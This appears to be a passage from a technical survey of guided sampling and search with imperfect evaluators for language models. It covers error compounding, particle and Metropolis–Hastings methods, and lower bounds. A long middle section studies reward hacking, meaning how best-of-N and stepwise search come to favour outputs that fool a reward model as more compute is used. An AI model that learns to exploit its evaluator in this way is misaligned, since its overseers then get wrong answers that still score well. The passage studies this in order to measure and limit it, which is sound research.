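Small errors at each step can compound into a very large one. If each score is within a factor of 1 + e of the average score one step later, it is within a factor of (1 + e)² of the average two steps later, and so on to the end, where the scores are exact. Over H steps, the overall error, meaning the factor between a score and the true value, can therefore reach (1 + e)^H. Conversely, Zhu and Lu show that an overall error of at most F implies an error of at most F² per step.

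In the hidden region, the errors compound. The special prefix has a score of 1 but a true value of (1 + e)^(H/3), because the evaluator underrates it a little more at each of the remaining steps. If F is this overall error, the lower bound is F². VGB's guarantee, on the order of H² × F⁴ moves, is consistent with this bound. Both are polynomial in H if F is constant and exponential in H if F is.

In other cases the errors cancel. In the earlier example with the letters a, b and c, the evaluator overrates every prefix ending in a by 10 per cent, which gives an error per step of about 5 per cent. For H = 1,000, the lower bound for the worst evaluator with that error per step is on the order of 10^14. But this evaluator's overall error never exceeds 10 per cent, because the inflation at one step does not carry over to the next, so VGB can use it in polynomial time. *Stein Guidance without Gradients*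 (2026), a paper on diffusion models, uses bounds that depend on the total Bellman error along a path and on how much that total varies between paths. An error that inflates every path equally does not change their proportions.

The kind of error an evaluator has may depend on how it was trained. Zhu and Lu point out that some training methods make each score agree with the average of the next scores, which controls the error per step. Others fit the evaluator to the final scores of rollouts, which is closer to controlling the overall error. The first approach has to become more precise as outputs get longer, while the second needs successful rollouts, which are rare on hard problems.

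### One guided path without correction

Step-by-step guided sampling builds a single output and never revises it. Zhu and Lu prove that it misplaces at most a share 2eH of the probability. At each step, the sampler continues from prefixes weighted by their own scores, but the next target weights them by the average scores of their continuations. This mismatch misplaces at most another 2e of the probability. Later steps cannot enlarge earlier errors, so the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each step.

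The bound reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, once e is 1/(2H), or 0.5 per cent for H = 100. This alone doesn't prove that the method fails there, but a simple example shows that the threshold is about right. Suppose the first digit of a binary string is 0 or 1 with equal probability and both prefixes have a score of 1, so the sampler picks each half of the time. After a 1, all scores rise by a factor of 1 + e at every step, and after a 0 they fall by the same factor. At H = 100 and e = 0.5 per cent, the first digit is 1 with probability 73 per cent under the target distribution, so the sampler misplaces 23 per cent of the probability. At e = 1 per cent it misplaces 38 per cent. Running the sampler again doesn't help, because every run has the same bias.

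### The cost of particle methods

Particle methods can correct this bias by comparing many partial outputs with one another. In the version that Zhu and Lu analyse, each particle draws its next step from the base model, and its weight in the resampling is its new score divided by its old one. To misplace at most a share δ of the probability, it is enough to have

N = L⁶ × H × (1 + e)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

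particles. The table compares this number with the lower bound for H = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1.

| Error per step e | Lower bound, order of magnitude | Particles that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 58,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 12 million |
| 10% | 575 | 10^29 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^11 | 10^109 |

The gap is enormous, and at moderate lengths the theorems say little about the true cost. However, both quantities grow as 1 + e raised to a multiple of H, so they agree on which errors make the cost polynomial. To keep (1 + e)^(aH) below H^c, for fixed numbers a and c, one needs

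ln(1 + e) ≤ (c/a) × ln H / H.

The permitted error per step therefore shrinks as log H / H, a little more slowly than the 1/H in Zhu and Lu's result. The next table gives the largest error for which each exponential factor stays below H².

| Length H | Lower bound stays below H² | Particle factor stays below H² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 0.23% |
| 10,000 | 0.28% | 0.03% |

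If the evaluator's error per step is above the first figure, every sampler needs more than about H² steps in the worst case. A particle method is certain to succeed in a polynomial number of steps if the error is below the second figure.

If the overall error is at most F, the exponential factor disappears and L⁶ × H × F⁶ / (2δ) particles are enough. Along any path, the weights multiply to the final score divided by the starting score, because the scores in between cancel. The expected future weights of two particles at the same step can then differ by at most a factor of L²F². Cubing this factor, summing over H steps and dividing by 2N gives a bound on the misplaced share. With F = 2 and the other numbers as before, about 2 million particles are enough.

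### Particle methods with errors that are small on average

Golowich and colleagues, in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, need the scores to be accurate only on average. Let C be the step-level coverage, and let G be the product of the two averages in VGB's average-case theorem, those of V̂/V and V/V̂. If G has the same limit at every depth and the final scores are exact, N particles misplace at most a share

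H × √(C × G / N).

Suppose H = 100, C = 2 and both averages are at most 2, so that G is at most 4. Eight million particles then keep the misplaced share below 10 per cent, which takes 800 million steps. Under similar conditions, the average-case theorem for VGB gave about 6 × 10^15 moves and guaranteed most outputs only a small fraction of their correct probability. The particles can also advance in parallel, so the computation takes 100 rounds, whereas VGB must make its moves one at a time.

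A variant of the theorem allows for rare but severe errors. If an evaluator scores some good prefixes close to zero, the average of V/V̂ becomes very large. In the variant, such prefixes add only their own probability under the target to the misplaced share. If they account for 0.01 per cent of the target at each of 100 steps, they add at most 1 percentage point. Overrating hopeless prefixes still does harm, because they take up places in the population that good prefixes would have had.

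Even with an exact evaluator, the standard particle method needs at least on the order of √H particles, while step-by-step guided sampling needs only one. In the example with 50 steps, half of the continuations are fatal, so with five particles, all five draw a fatal continuation at the same step in about 80 per cent of runs. With ten particles, this happens in about 5 per cent of runs.

Golowich and colleagues remove this weakness by changing how the population grows. Their method picks a random member of the current population, draws one continuation and accepts it with a probability proportional to the new score divided by the old one, repeating until it has N new members. A bad draw then wastes one attempt but leaves the prefix in the population. A single particle is enough when the values are exact, and the misplaced share still falls as 1/√N when they are not.

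Both versions fix the population at each step without using later scores. Golowich and colleagues prove that every such method needs more particles as H grows, even if all scores are within a factor of about 20 of the true values. But the proven minimum is only log H / (4 log log H), which is 1.3 for an output of a million steps, while the known methods need at least on the order of H. Using later scores to revise earlier choices might close part of this gap. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) proposes a particle method that does this by keeping earlier prefixes available for resampling.

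### Correcting whole outputs

The Metropolis–Hastings correction, a standard technique in statistics, works with one path at a time. The sampler writes a complete output with step-by-step guidance and computes how strongly the guidance favoured it compared with the target. It then writes a second output independently and does the same calculation. If the guidance favoured the new output less by this measure, the sampler switches to it. Otherwise it switches with a probability that corrects for the difference. As the sampler repeats this comparison with new outputs, the distribution of the current output approaches the target.

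Each step can distort an output's probability by at most a factor of 1 + e, so the whole output is off by at most about (1 + e)^H. Zhu and Lu prove that each round multiplies the misplaced share by at most

1 − (1 + e)^(−2H).

For H = 100 and e = 1 per cent, this is 0.86, so about 31 rounds reduce the misplaced share to 1 per cent. At e = 10 per cent, the same reduction could take nearly a billion rounds.

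The sampler also needs the average score of the possible continuations at every step, which it can only estimate from a pool of draws. Errors in these estimates would normally make each decision to switch slightly wrong, and the mistakes would build up over the rounds. Zhu and Lu avoid this by treating the discarded draws as part of the output. The probability of the whole procedure, including its discards, is then known exactly, so the switching rule is exact too. The pools need on the order of H² draws per step to keep the number of rounds low.

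If e is on the order of 1/H, the correction takes about L × H³ total computation, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with L⁶ × H² / δ for the particle method. The correction is therefore better for high precision or when scores can change sharply in one step, and the particle method is better for long outputs.

### The price of a constant error factor

With a constant overall error, both VGB and particle methods need about H² steps, compared with only H when the values are exact. In 2010, Thomas Hayes and Alistair Sinclair asked whether any method could do better than H². Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) prove in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that none can, apart from logarithmic factors. Any sampler that misplaces at most a tenth of the probability needs at least on the order of H² / (log H)² queries in the worst case, even if the scores of finished outputs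 are exact.

In the construction, the first digit of the output takes a preferred value somewhat more than half of the time. Sampling in the right proportions requires identifying that value. The evaluator's errors spread the evidence about it thinly over the tree, and the number of queries needed grows as it does when testing a coin for bias. Detecting that a coin favours heads by a margin of 1/H takes about H² tosses.

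The bound assumes no prior information about the target. If the target is known to be one of K distributions, about H × √(log K) queries are enough, again for a constant error factor and ignoring smaller factors. For a million candidates, √(log K) is only 3.7, so the number of queries grows almost in proportion to H.

A simplified version of the algorithm shows how this knowledge helps. The sampler draws text from the average of all K candidate distributions and, as it goes, compares each prefix's probability under that average with the evaluator's estimate. Suppose the estimates are accurate to within a factor of R. If the estimate for some prefix is at least 2R times the average, the true distribution must give that prefix at least twice the average probability. At most half of the candidates can do so, and the sampler discards the rest. With a million candidates, this can happen at most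 20 times, after which the average is close enough to the target for the sampler to correct the remaining difference.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi offer this as a simple model of test-time training, in which a program updates the base model's weights during a search, using the evaluator's feedback on the current problem. The algorithm must list every candidate, which is impossible for the distributions a neural network can represent. It is also unclear how large the class can be before the advantage disappears. The upper bound becomes quadratic in H when log K reaches H², but the proof that quadratic growth is necessary uses a class with log K of about H⁴.

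### Errors in distance and errors in value

These results have close counterparts in the older theory of A\*. As the earlier comparison with VGB showed, a multiplicative error in the score acts like an absolute error in the heuristic on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the base model takes each remaining correct step with probability one half, a score that is wrong by a factor of 8 corresponds to a heuristic that is wrong by three steps.

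| Growth of the error | A\* on a tree with one goal, b = 2 | Guided sampling with exact final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | E steps: about 2^E × H nodes | Factor F: about H² × F⁴ moves |
| Slow | c × log₂ H steps: about H^(c+1) nodes | Factor H^c: about H^(2+4c) moves |
| In proportion to the distance left | Relative error e: at least about 2^(eH/(2−e)) nodes | Factor 1 + e per step: at least about (1 + e)^(2H/3) steps |

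The results on the left are from Pohl and Gaschnig, and the upper bounds on the right are from VGB. In the last row, an error factor of 1 + e per step compounds to (1 + e)^n when n steps remain. Its logarithm is proportional to n, just as a relative error in a heuristic is proportional to the remaining distance. This is why the permitted error shrinks as log H / H in both theories.

The table is an informal comparison, not a theorem from either field, and the numbers for the two methods can differ greatly. For H = 100 and an error of three steps, A\* expands at most 801 nodes, while the corresponding factor of 8 gives 41 million moves for VGB, ignoring constant factors.

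The analogy is also inexact because a value averages over all continuations, while a heuristic measures the distance to the nearest solution. A prefix with 20 binary steps left has about a million possible completions. If 1,000 of them are correct and the base model picks each step at random, the value is about 2^(−10). That corresponds to a distance of 10 steps, although every solution is 20 steps away. The two measures agree if only one completion is correct.

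The tasks differ too, since A\* stops at one solution, whereas a sampler has to produce all good outputs in the right proportions. Some of the lower bounds matter for both tasks. In Zhu and Lu's construction, finding even one high-scoring output requires finding the hidden region, because all outputs elsewhere score far lower. But the quadratic lower bound comes entirely from the frequency of the first digit, which someone who needs just one good output can ignore.

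Golowich and colleagues first tested pure sampling, using a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the first 64 tokens of a short story. The base model already had the right distribution, but 50 evaluators pulled it towards other styles, such as that of a news article. This pull weakened to zero by the last token. Larger evaluator errors led to larger sampling errors, consistent with the theory.

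Golowich and colleagues then used a particle method to solve problems from MATH-500 with a learned process evaluator. With 32 particles, it was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. But when they made the evaluator's scores more or less extreme on ten of the problems, the settings with larger measured errors often gave more correct answers. They suspect that more extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also abandon some correct ones. This distorts the distribution, but does little harm if any correct answer will do. In the story experiments, the measured errors were too large for the theorem to guarantee anything at the numbers of particles used, yet adding particles still brought the samples closer to the target.

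## Theory of exploitation: when more search lowers true quality

Most guarantees for guided sampling assume correct scores for finished outputs, so the evaluator's errors on unfinished outputs affect only how much computation the search needs. But if some finished outputs get scores that are too high, the search can quickly return a bad output, and more computation can make the result worse.

Suppose the base model writes a correct output with probability 0.2. With probability 0.001 it writes a fooling output, a wrong one that scores higher than every correct one. All other wrong outputs score lower than the correct ones. By ordinary standards this evaluator is excellent. Given a random correct output and a random wrong one, it ranks the correct one higher 799 times in 800. Best-of-N succeeds if the N draws include no fooling output and at least one correct output, which happens with probability

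0.999^N − 0.799^N.

| Outputs drawn, N | Returns a correct output | Returns a fooling output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 97% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | over 99.99% |

The success rate peaks at N = 24 and then falls. The average winning score keeps rising with N, so the decline can't be detected from the scores.

### How far best-of-N can amplify an error

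Best-of-N can return only an output that it has drawn. If the base model produces an output with probability π, then N draws contain Nπ copies of it on average, so the chance of returning it is at most Nπ. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of any output, or set of outputs, by at most N.

A search that reliably finds a correct output needs N to be a few times 1/p, where p is the base model's success rate. If fooling outputs have probability q, the risk of returning one is then at most a few times q/p. In the example, q/p is 1/200, so a well-chosen N works well. On a harder problem, where correct and fooling outputs each have probability 1/1000, the best N is about 700 and succeeds only 25 per cent of the time.

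Best-of-N is also fairly easy to test, because it can raise the rate of fooling outputs by a factor of at most N. If someone inspects 100,000 of the base model's outputs and finds no fooling ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that the base model's rate is below 3 in 100,000. If that bound holds, best-of-1,000 will return a fooling output at most 3 per cent of the time on similar problems.

### Choosing at every step

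Now suppose that the search draws m continuations at each step and keeps the one with the highest score. By the same argument, each choice multiplies the probability of a continuation by at most m. Over H steps, the probability of a whole output can grow by a factor of up to

m^H,

although the search calls the evaluator only m × H times. With m = 4 and H = 50, it makes 200 calls. Best-of-200 uses the same number of calls and multiplies probabilities by at most 200, whereas the stepwise search can multiply them by 4^50, or about 10^30.

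For example, suppose the evaluator gives the highest scores to steps written in an overconfident tone, and the base model writes one step in ten that way. The base model would then produce a 50-step output that is overconfident throughout with a probability of 10^−50. A search that keeps the best of 50 continuations at each step finds an overconfident one at 99.5 per cent of steps, and 77 per cent of its outputs are overconfident throughout. Best-of-2,500 uses the same number of evaluator calls, but would return such an output with a probability of at most 2.5 × 10^−47.

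Guided search also needs this amplification to find good outputs when they are rare. In the earlier 50-step example, where half of the continuations at each step are fatal, the model produces a good output with probability 2^−50 without search. With an exact value function, keeping the best of 10 continuations per step finds a good output 95 per cent of the time, using 500 calls.

The factor m^H is an upper limit, and a search approaches it only if the evaluator favours the bad path at every step. If the evaluator overrates the path at only j steps, the factor is at most m^j, so an error at the last step alone contributes at most m. Small errors can still compound when the search samples in proportion to the scores instead of taking the best. In the example by Rohatgi and colleagues with the letters a, b and c, the evaluator overrates every prefix ending in a by 10 per cent. The sampler then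 produces the string of all a's about 100 times as often as it should at H = 100, and about 10^20 times as often at H = 1,000.

Inspecting the base model's outputs cannot rule out errors as rare as these. To find out whether stepwise search exploits an evaluator, a developer has to examine the outputs of the search itself, at the settings users will run.

### The ceiling on resampling

Another simple procedure draws outputs until the evaluator accepts one. Its success rate equals the ceiling in the formula from Iyengar. For a base model with success rate p and an evaluator that accepts correct outputs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, that is

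pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ceiling at any budget is 95 per cent on a problem that the base model solves half the time, and 49 per cent on one it solves 5 per cent of the time.

The evaluator multiplies the odds of being correct by t/f, which is 18 here. A base model with a 5 per cent success rate starts at odds of 1 to 19. Raising this to 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, means multiplying the odds by 361, so with t = 0.9 the evaluator's false-accept rate could be at most 0.25 per cent. For a base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the limit is about 0.005 per cent. On hard problems, the tolerable false-accept rate shrinks in proportion to the base model's success rate.

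The ceiling matters little for small budgets. Iyengar proves that, with N draws and a false-accept rate of f, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f compared with an evaluator that has the same t and no false acceptances. For ten draws and a false-accept rate of 0.1 per cent, the loss is at most one percentage point.

### The evaluator's error curve

An evaluator that gives graded scores has no single pair of error rates. Raising the acceptance threshold lowers both t and f. The curve that plots t against f for every threshold is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, for a given question, this curve and the base model's success rate p determine the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N. For best-of-N, the accuracy is

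1 − N(1 − p) × ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f))]^(N−1) df.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that another draw scores below a wrong output at position f on the curve. The search selects a wrong output if all N − 1 other draws score below it. Adding up these cases gives the failure rate.

With a very large budget, accuracy depends only on the start of the curve, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes. If the curve's slope at the origin is k, both methods approach an accuracy of kp / (kp + 1 − p). A slope of 18 and a success rate of 5 per cent again give 49 per cent. If some correct outputs score above every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

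Dorner and colleagues also prove that more draws never lower the accuracy of best-of-N if the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. The opening example violates this condition. As the threshold falls from the top, it first admits only fooling outputs, so the curve starts flat along the horizontal axis, then jumps to t = 1. The slope at the origin is therefore zero, and accuracy approaches zero as the number of draws grows.

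The gain in accuracy from a second draw, by contrast, depends on the whole area A under the curve and equals p(1 − p)(2A − 1). In the example, A is 799/800, and the second draw raises accuracy from 20 to 36 per cent. Results at small budgets are therefore weak evidence about results at large ones. For any tested range of N, evaluators that match the results arbitrarily closely can still drive accuracy to either zero or 100 per cent as N grows further. If the fooling outputs in the example had a probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and best-of-1,000,000 only 37 per cent.

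Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Evaluators with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few draws, but their results diverged as the number of draws grew. The researchers also scored 1,000 answers to each of a sample of questions, estimated the curves, and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. Such predictions need labelled answers to the same question, which are seldom available in practice.

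The ceiling may also limit training. Dorner and colleagues show that reinforcement learning against an accept-or-reject evaluator approaches the same distribution as resampling when the penalty for diverging from the base model goes to zero.

Picking the top-scoring output can be more or less accurate than accepting outputs above a fixed threshold. Iyengar shows that, with enough samples, the top-scoring output is correct as often as outputs at the very top of the score range, whereas the accuracy of the threshold method depends on the average accuracy of all accepted outputs. On MATH-500, choosing the highest combined score from many evaluators gave 86 to 93 per cent accuracy, compared with about 81 per cent for accepting answers on the verdict of language-model judges. On GPQA, choosing the highest score was less accurate, at about 43 per cent, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single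 judge's verdict.

The accuracy of best-of-N can change direction more than once as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that it changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, but the claim needs the further condition that average quality, as a function of the score, also changes direction at most once. Suppose instead that the correct outputs are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the score and between the 99th and 99.9th. Best-of-N is then right 11 per cent of the time for N = 1, 13 per cent for N = 2, 8 per cent for N = 7 and 70 per cent for N = 255, after which its accuracy falls towards zero. A developer who stopped at the first decline would choose N = 2 and miss most of the possible gain.

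### When errors have thin tails

In the opening example, the highest scores all belong to bad outputs. If errors are spread more evenly, search can keep helping however far it goes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true quality plus an error, and ask what happens to average quality among outputs that score above a rising threshold. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

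Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow the normal distribution, with means of zero and standard deviations of σ_V for quality and σ_X for error. An output with score u then has an expected quality of

u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

A fixed share of any increase in the score reflects higher true quality, so expected quality rises with the winning score. The table shows expected quality under best-of-N, in standard deviations above the base model's average.

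| Outputs drawn, N | Error as large as the variation in quality | Error ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.48 |

Even a very noisy evaluator slows progress here but does not lower expected quality. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that expected quality grows without limit if quality has no upper bound and the evaluator's error is independent of quality and has a thinner tail than any exponential distribution.

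The gains disappear when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their tails are thicker than that of any exponential distribution. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, while the error exceeds x with a probability of about 1/x³. An output of quality 10 then has a probability of about 10^−23, but an error of 10 occurs about once in a thousand outputs, so a score of 10 is almost certainly due to error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the error's tail is sufficiently thicker than quality's, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Unlike in the opening example, it does not fall below that average, because an independent error is as likely to affect a good output as a bad one.

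To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 outputs of a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores also found no very large scores, though it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. By the theorem, thin-tailed errors that are independent of quality should be harmless, but other researchers have measured true quality falling under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors depend on quality.

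One of their examples shows how much this matters. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 are scored with a normal error that has a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. Outputs aren't overrated on average at any level of quality, and all the tails are thin. But very high scores almost always come from middling outputs with large errors, so the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold can't exceed 1 in the limit as the threshold rises.

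Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same effect for answers that are either right or wrong. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest among the wrong ones. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the means decide the contest for small N and the spreads decide it for large N. When correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls to zero. The turning point is at roughly

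N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Take a difference in means of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the turning point is near 10^14 draws and has no practical importance. At 1.5 it is near 3,000, and at 2 it is near 7, although the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. A small change in the spread of wrong answers can therefore decide whether a practical search runs into exploitation.

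Yano and colleagues used several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and base model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had larger variance, and under those conditions more search can eventually lower accuracy. They also tested a rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores during the search and stops near the estimated point where accuracy starts to fall. The rule needs no correctness labels because it treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers, so it would fail on a problem where wrong answers score higher on average. With the reward model most prone to exploitation, the rule improved accuracy in the cases where more draws lowered it.

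### Average error and the value of caution

The theories above need the distribution of scores among good and bad outputs. Developers more often know an evaluator's mean squared error on the base model's outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what that number guarantees. Let ε² be the mean squared error, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C be the coverage, here the average ratio of the target's probability to the base model's over outputs drawn from the target. The expected quality of best-of-N then falls short of the target's by at most about

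C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²),

apart from constant factors. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough output, which falls as N grows. The second is the cost of exploitation, and it follows from the limit on amplification. Because best-of-N multiplies every probability by at most N, the mean squared error on the outputs it returns is at most N × ε², and the average size of the error is at most the square root of that.

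For ε = 0.01 and C = 20, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the two terms balance at about 160 draws, where each is 0.13. At 10,000 draws, the second term reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Even such a small average error allows complete failure, because one output in 10,000 can be worthless and still get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N degrades at this rate on some problems, up to logarithmic factors.

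They also prove that no method, no matter how much compute it uses, can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ × √(C × ε²), which is 0.011 in this example. Best-of-N can come close to this limit if no output is much more than C times as likely under the target as under the base model. This condition holds for right-or-wrong answers when the target is the set of all correct outputs, because every ratio is then 1/p. Best-of-N still needs a well-chosen N, however. In the opening example, C is 5, and ε² is about 0.001 if outputs that fool the evaluator score 1 and correct ones score 0.99. The recommended number of draws, C × log(1/ε), is then about 17, close to the true optimum of 24.

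For other problems, Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method. It aims to return each output with probability

base(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows only in proportion to the score, so the method multiplies no output's probability by more than about 1/β, however many outputs it draws. Extra draws only bring its results closer to this fixed distribution.

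If the other wrong outputs in the opening example score 0 and β is set to the value the theory recommends, about 0.014, the method raises the probability of a fooling output from 0.1 to 0.57 per cent and returns a correct output 99.4 per cent of the time. That success rate doesn't fall when the number of draws rises to 1,000 or 1,000,000. If β is far too small, however, the method selects only the highest-scoring outputs and, like best-of-N, returns fooling ones.

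With the right β, the method's shortfall is on the order of √(C × ε²), which matches the limit for all methods up to a constant factor. Finding that β requires knowing roughly how large the evaluator's errors are and how good the coverage is. The result about larger budgets also applies only to the guaranteed level of quality, so actual quality can decline with more draws if it starts out above that level.

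Huang and colleagues tested both methods with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 outputs per problem. With a weak evaluator on GSM8K, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single draw, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error. With better evaluators, the two methods often performed about equally. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because they used the best value of β for each task but a fixed, large N for best-of-N.

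A simpler form of caution, soft best-of-N, draws N outputs and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring outputs a greater chance. Khalaf and colleagues tune the strength of this preference on problems where they know the true quality. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) found that selection favoured overrated candidates more as the number of candidates grew. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both task completion and safety under every type of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the errors of real reward models need not be the worst possible for a given average error, so a method that adapts to them may do better than the general theory allows.

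### When an exact checker has the last word

Exploitation requires the search to accept an output based on a fallible score. If the search returns only candidates that pass an exact check, a misleading score can waste work but can't cause a wrong answer. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies this arrangement when the exact check is resource-intensive. The search draws candidates, ranks them by a score that takes fewer resources to compute, and decides which ones to check.

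In the opening example, suppose drawing and scoring an output takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 10. Finding a correct output takes five draws on average, so checking every output drawn takes 55 units. With a perfect score, the search would check only the correct output and take 15 units. With the flawed score, it also checks the fooling outputs it meets, which raises the average to 15.05. The fooling outputs that make best-of-1,000 wrong 63 per cent of the time add 0.3 per cent to the effort when outputs are checked.

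If the search is given the probability that an output with each score is correct, the best rule is to check outputs whose probability is above a threshold. Let J be the expected number of units used by starting afresh. Checking an output that is correct with probability h uses 10 units and saves J units with probability h, so it is worthwhile if h is greater than 10/J. In the example J is 15, so the search should check any output that is more than two-thirds likely to be correct.

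Usually the search doesn't know these probabilities. For this case, Dughmi and colleagues give an algorithm that works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it draws new outputs, adds them to the unchecked ones, and checks those with the highest scores. If a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, the algorithm's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best rule with full knowledge. Without some such assumption, no method can guarantee a fixed factor. In the worst case, any method costs at least r/4 times the optimum, where r is the cost of checking an output divided by the cost of drawing one. But checking every output regardless of score costs at most (1 + r) times the optimum, or 11 times in this example.

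Dughmi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 27 problems from a mathematics competition and 83 programming problems, all of which the base model had solved at least once in 512 attempts. Each check again counted as ten draws towards the budget. The algorithm always found a correct output. A policy with the same average budget but fixed numbers of draws and checks succeeded in 74 per cent of the mathematics trials and 88 per cent of the programming trials. A fixed policy that always succeeded used 2.9 times the algorithm's budget in mathematics and 5.5 times in programming.

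These experiments also show that the score would have been unsafe to use on its own. Even with the most efficient budget, chosen in hindsight, the mathematics trials needed an average of 46 checks, so about 45 wrong answers ranked above the first correct one. The checker compared answers with the published solution, which doesn't exist for an unsolved problem. If the final check is a set of unit tests with gaps, it will also accept some wrong answers, which again limits how much resampling can help.

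When a fallible score guides the individual steps, the search can waste unlimited computation even if the final check is exact. In the stepwise search that favours an overconfident tone, 77 per cent of runs produce outputs that are overconfident throughout. If those outputs are always wrong, the checker rejects them and the search has to start again. If the score steers every run into a branch with no correct outputs, the search never ends. A simple precaution is to use half of the computation for blind sampling with the same checker, which keeps the total within about twice what blind sampling alone would need. That is still far too much computation when good outputs have a probability of 2^−50.

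## Controlled experiments with evaluators whose errors are known

Experimenters who know the right answers can measure how an evaluator's mistakes affect a search. Some take an exact checker and introduce errors into its results at a chosen rate. Others train an evaluator on a task that also has an exact checker, then run the same search with each. When quality depends on human preference and no exact checker exists, experimenters can treat a large evaluator's scores as the true quality and train smaller evaluators to imitate them.

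### An exact checker with deliberate mistakes

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, simulated evaluators of different accuracies. CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird question sets and short Python programs for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The simulated evaluator compared each program's result with the correct one and computed a score s between 0 and 1. It reported s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise, so at τ = 0.9 it gave the top score to one completely wrong program in ten.

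Chen and colleagues used these scores in three procedures. Best-of-5 picked the highest-scoring of five programs. In iterative correction, the base model revised its best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search built programs one line or clause at a time, giving each new step the highest score among the base model's completions of that partial program.

Best-of-5 improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than the other two procedures at τ = 0.8 and below, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook them. Iterative correction was usually no better than best-of-5 until the evaluator was perfect. With a perfect evaluator, the shares of correct answers were as follows:

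| Task | One attempt, no search | Best-of-5 | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 16.0% | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 39.4% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

The advantage of tree search over best-of-5 was statistically significant only on Spider. On GSM8K, tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems. On Bird, it failed on 25 questions that iterative correction solved. In 12 of these, several partial programs had the same score and the search picked a wrong one. Such ties can occur even with a perfect checker of finished programs, because it may score every step 0 until some completion succeeds.

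Tree search probably suffers more from false acceptances because it takes the highest of several scores at every step. If all five completions at a step are completely wrong, at least one of them gets the top score 67 per cent of the time at τ = 0.8 and 41 per cent of the time at τ = 0.9.

Tree search also used far more computation than the other procedures, taking at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because it generated so many completions. Comparing it with best-of-50 or best-of-100 would have been fairer, especially with a perfect evaluator, because extra samples then can't make the result worse.

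### Ninety per cent accuracy with real errors

Chen and colleagues also tested language models as evaluators. They measured accuracy as the share of program pairs, one correct and one wrong, in which the correct program scored higher. For the simulated evaluator with scores of 0 and 1, this share equals τ, counting each tie as half, so the language models' accuracies are roughly comparable to τ.

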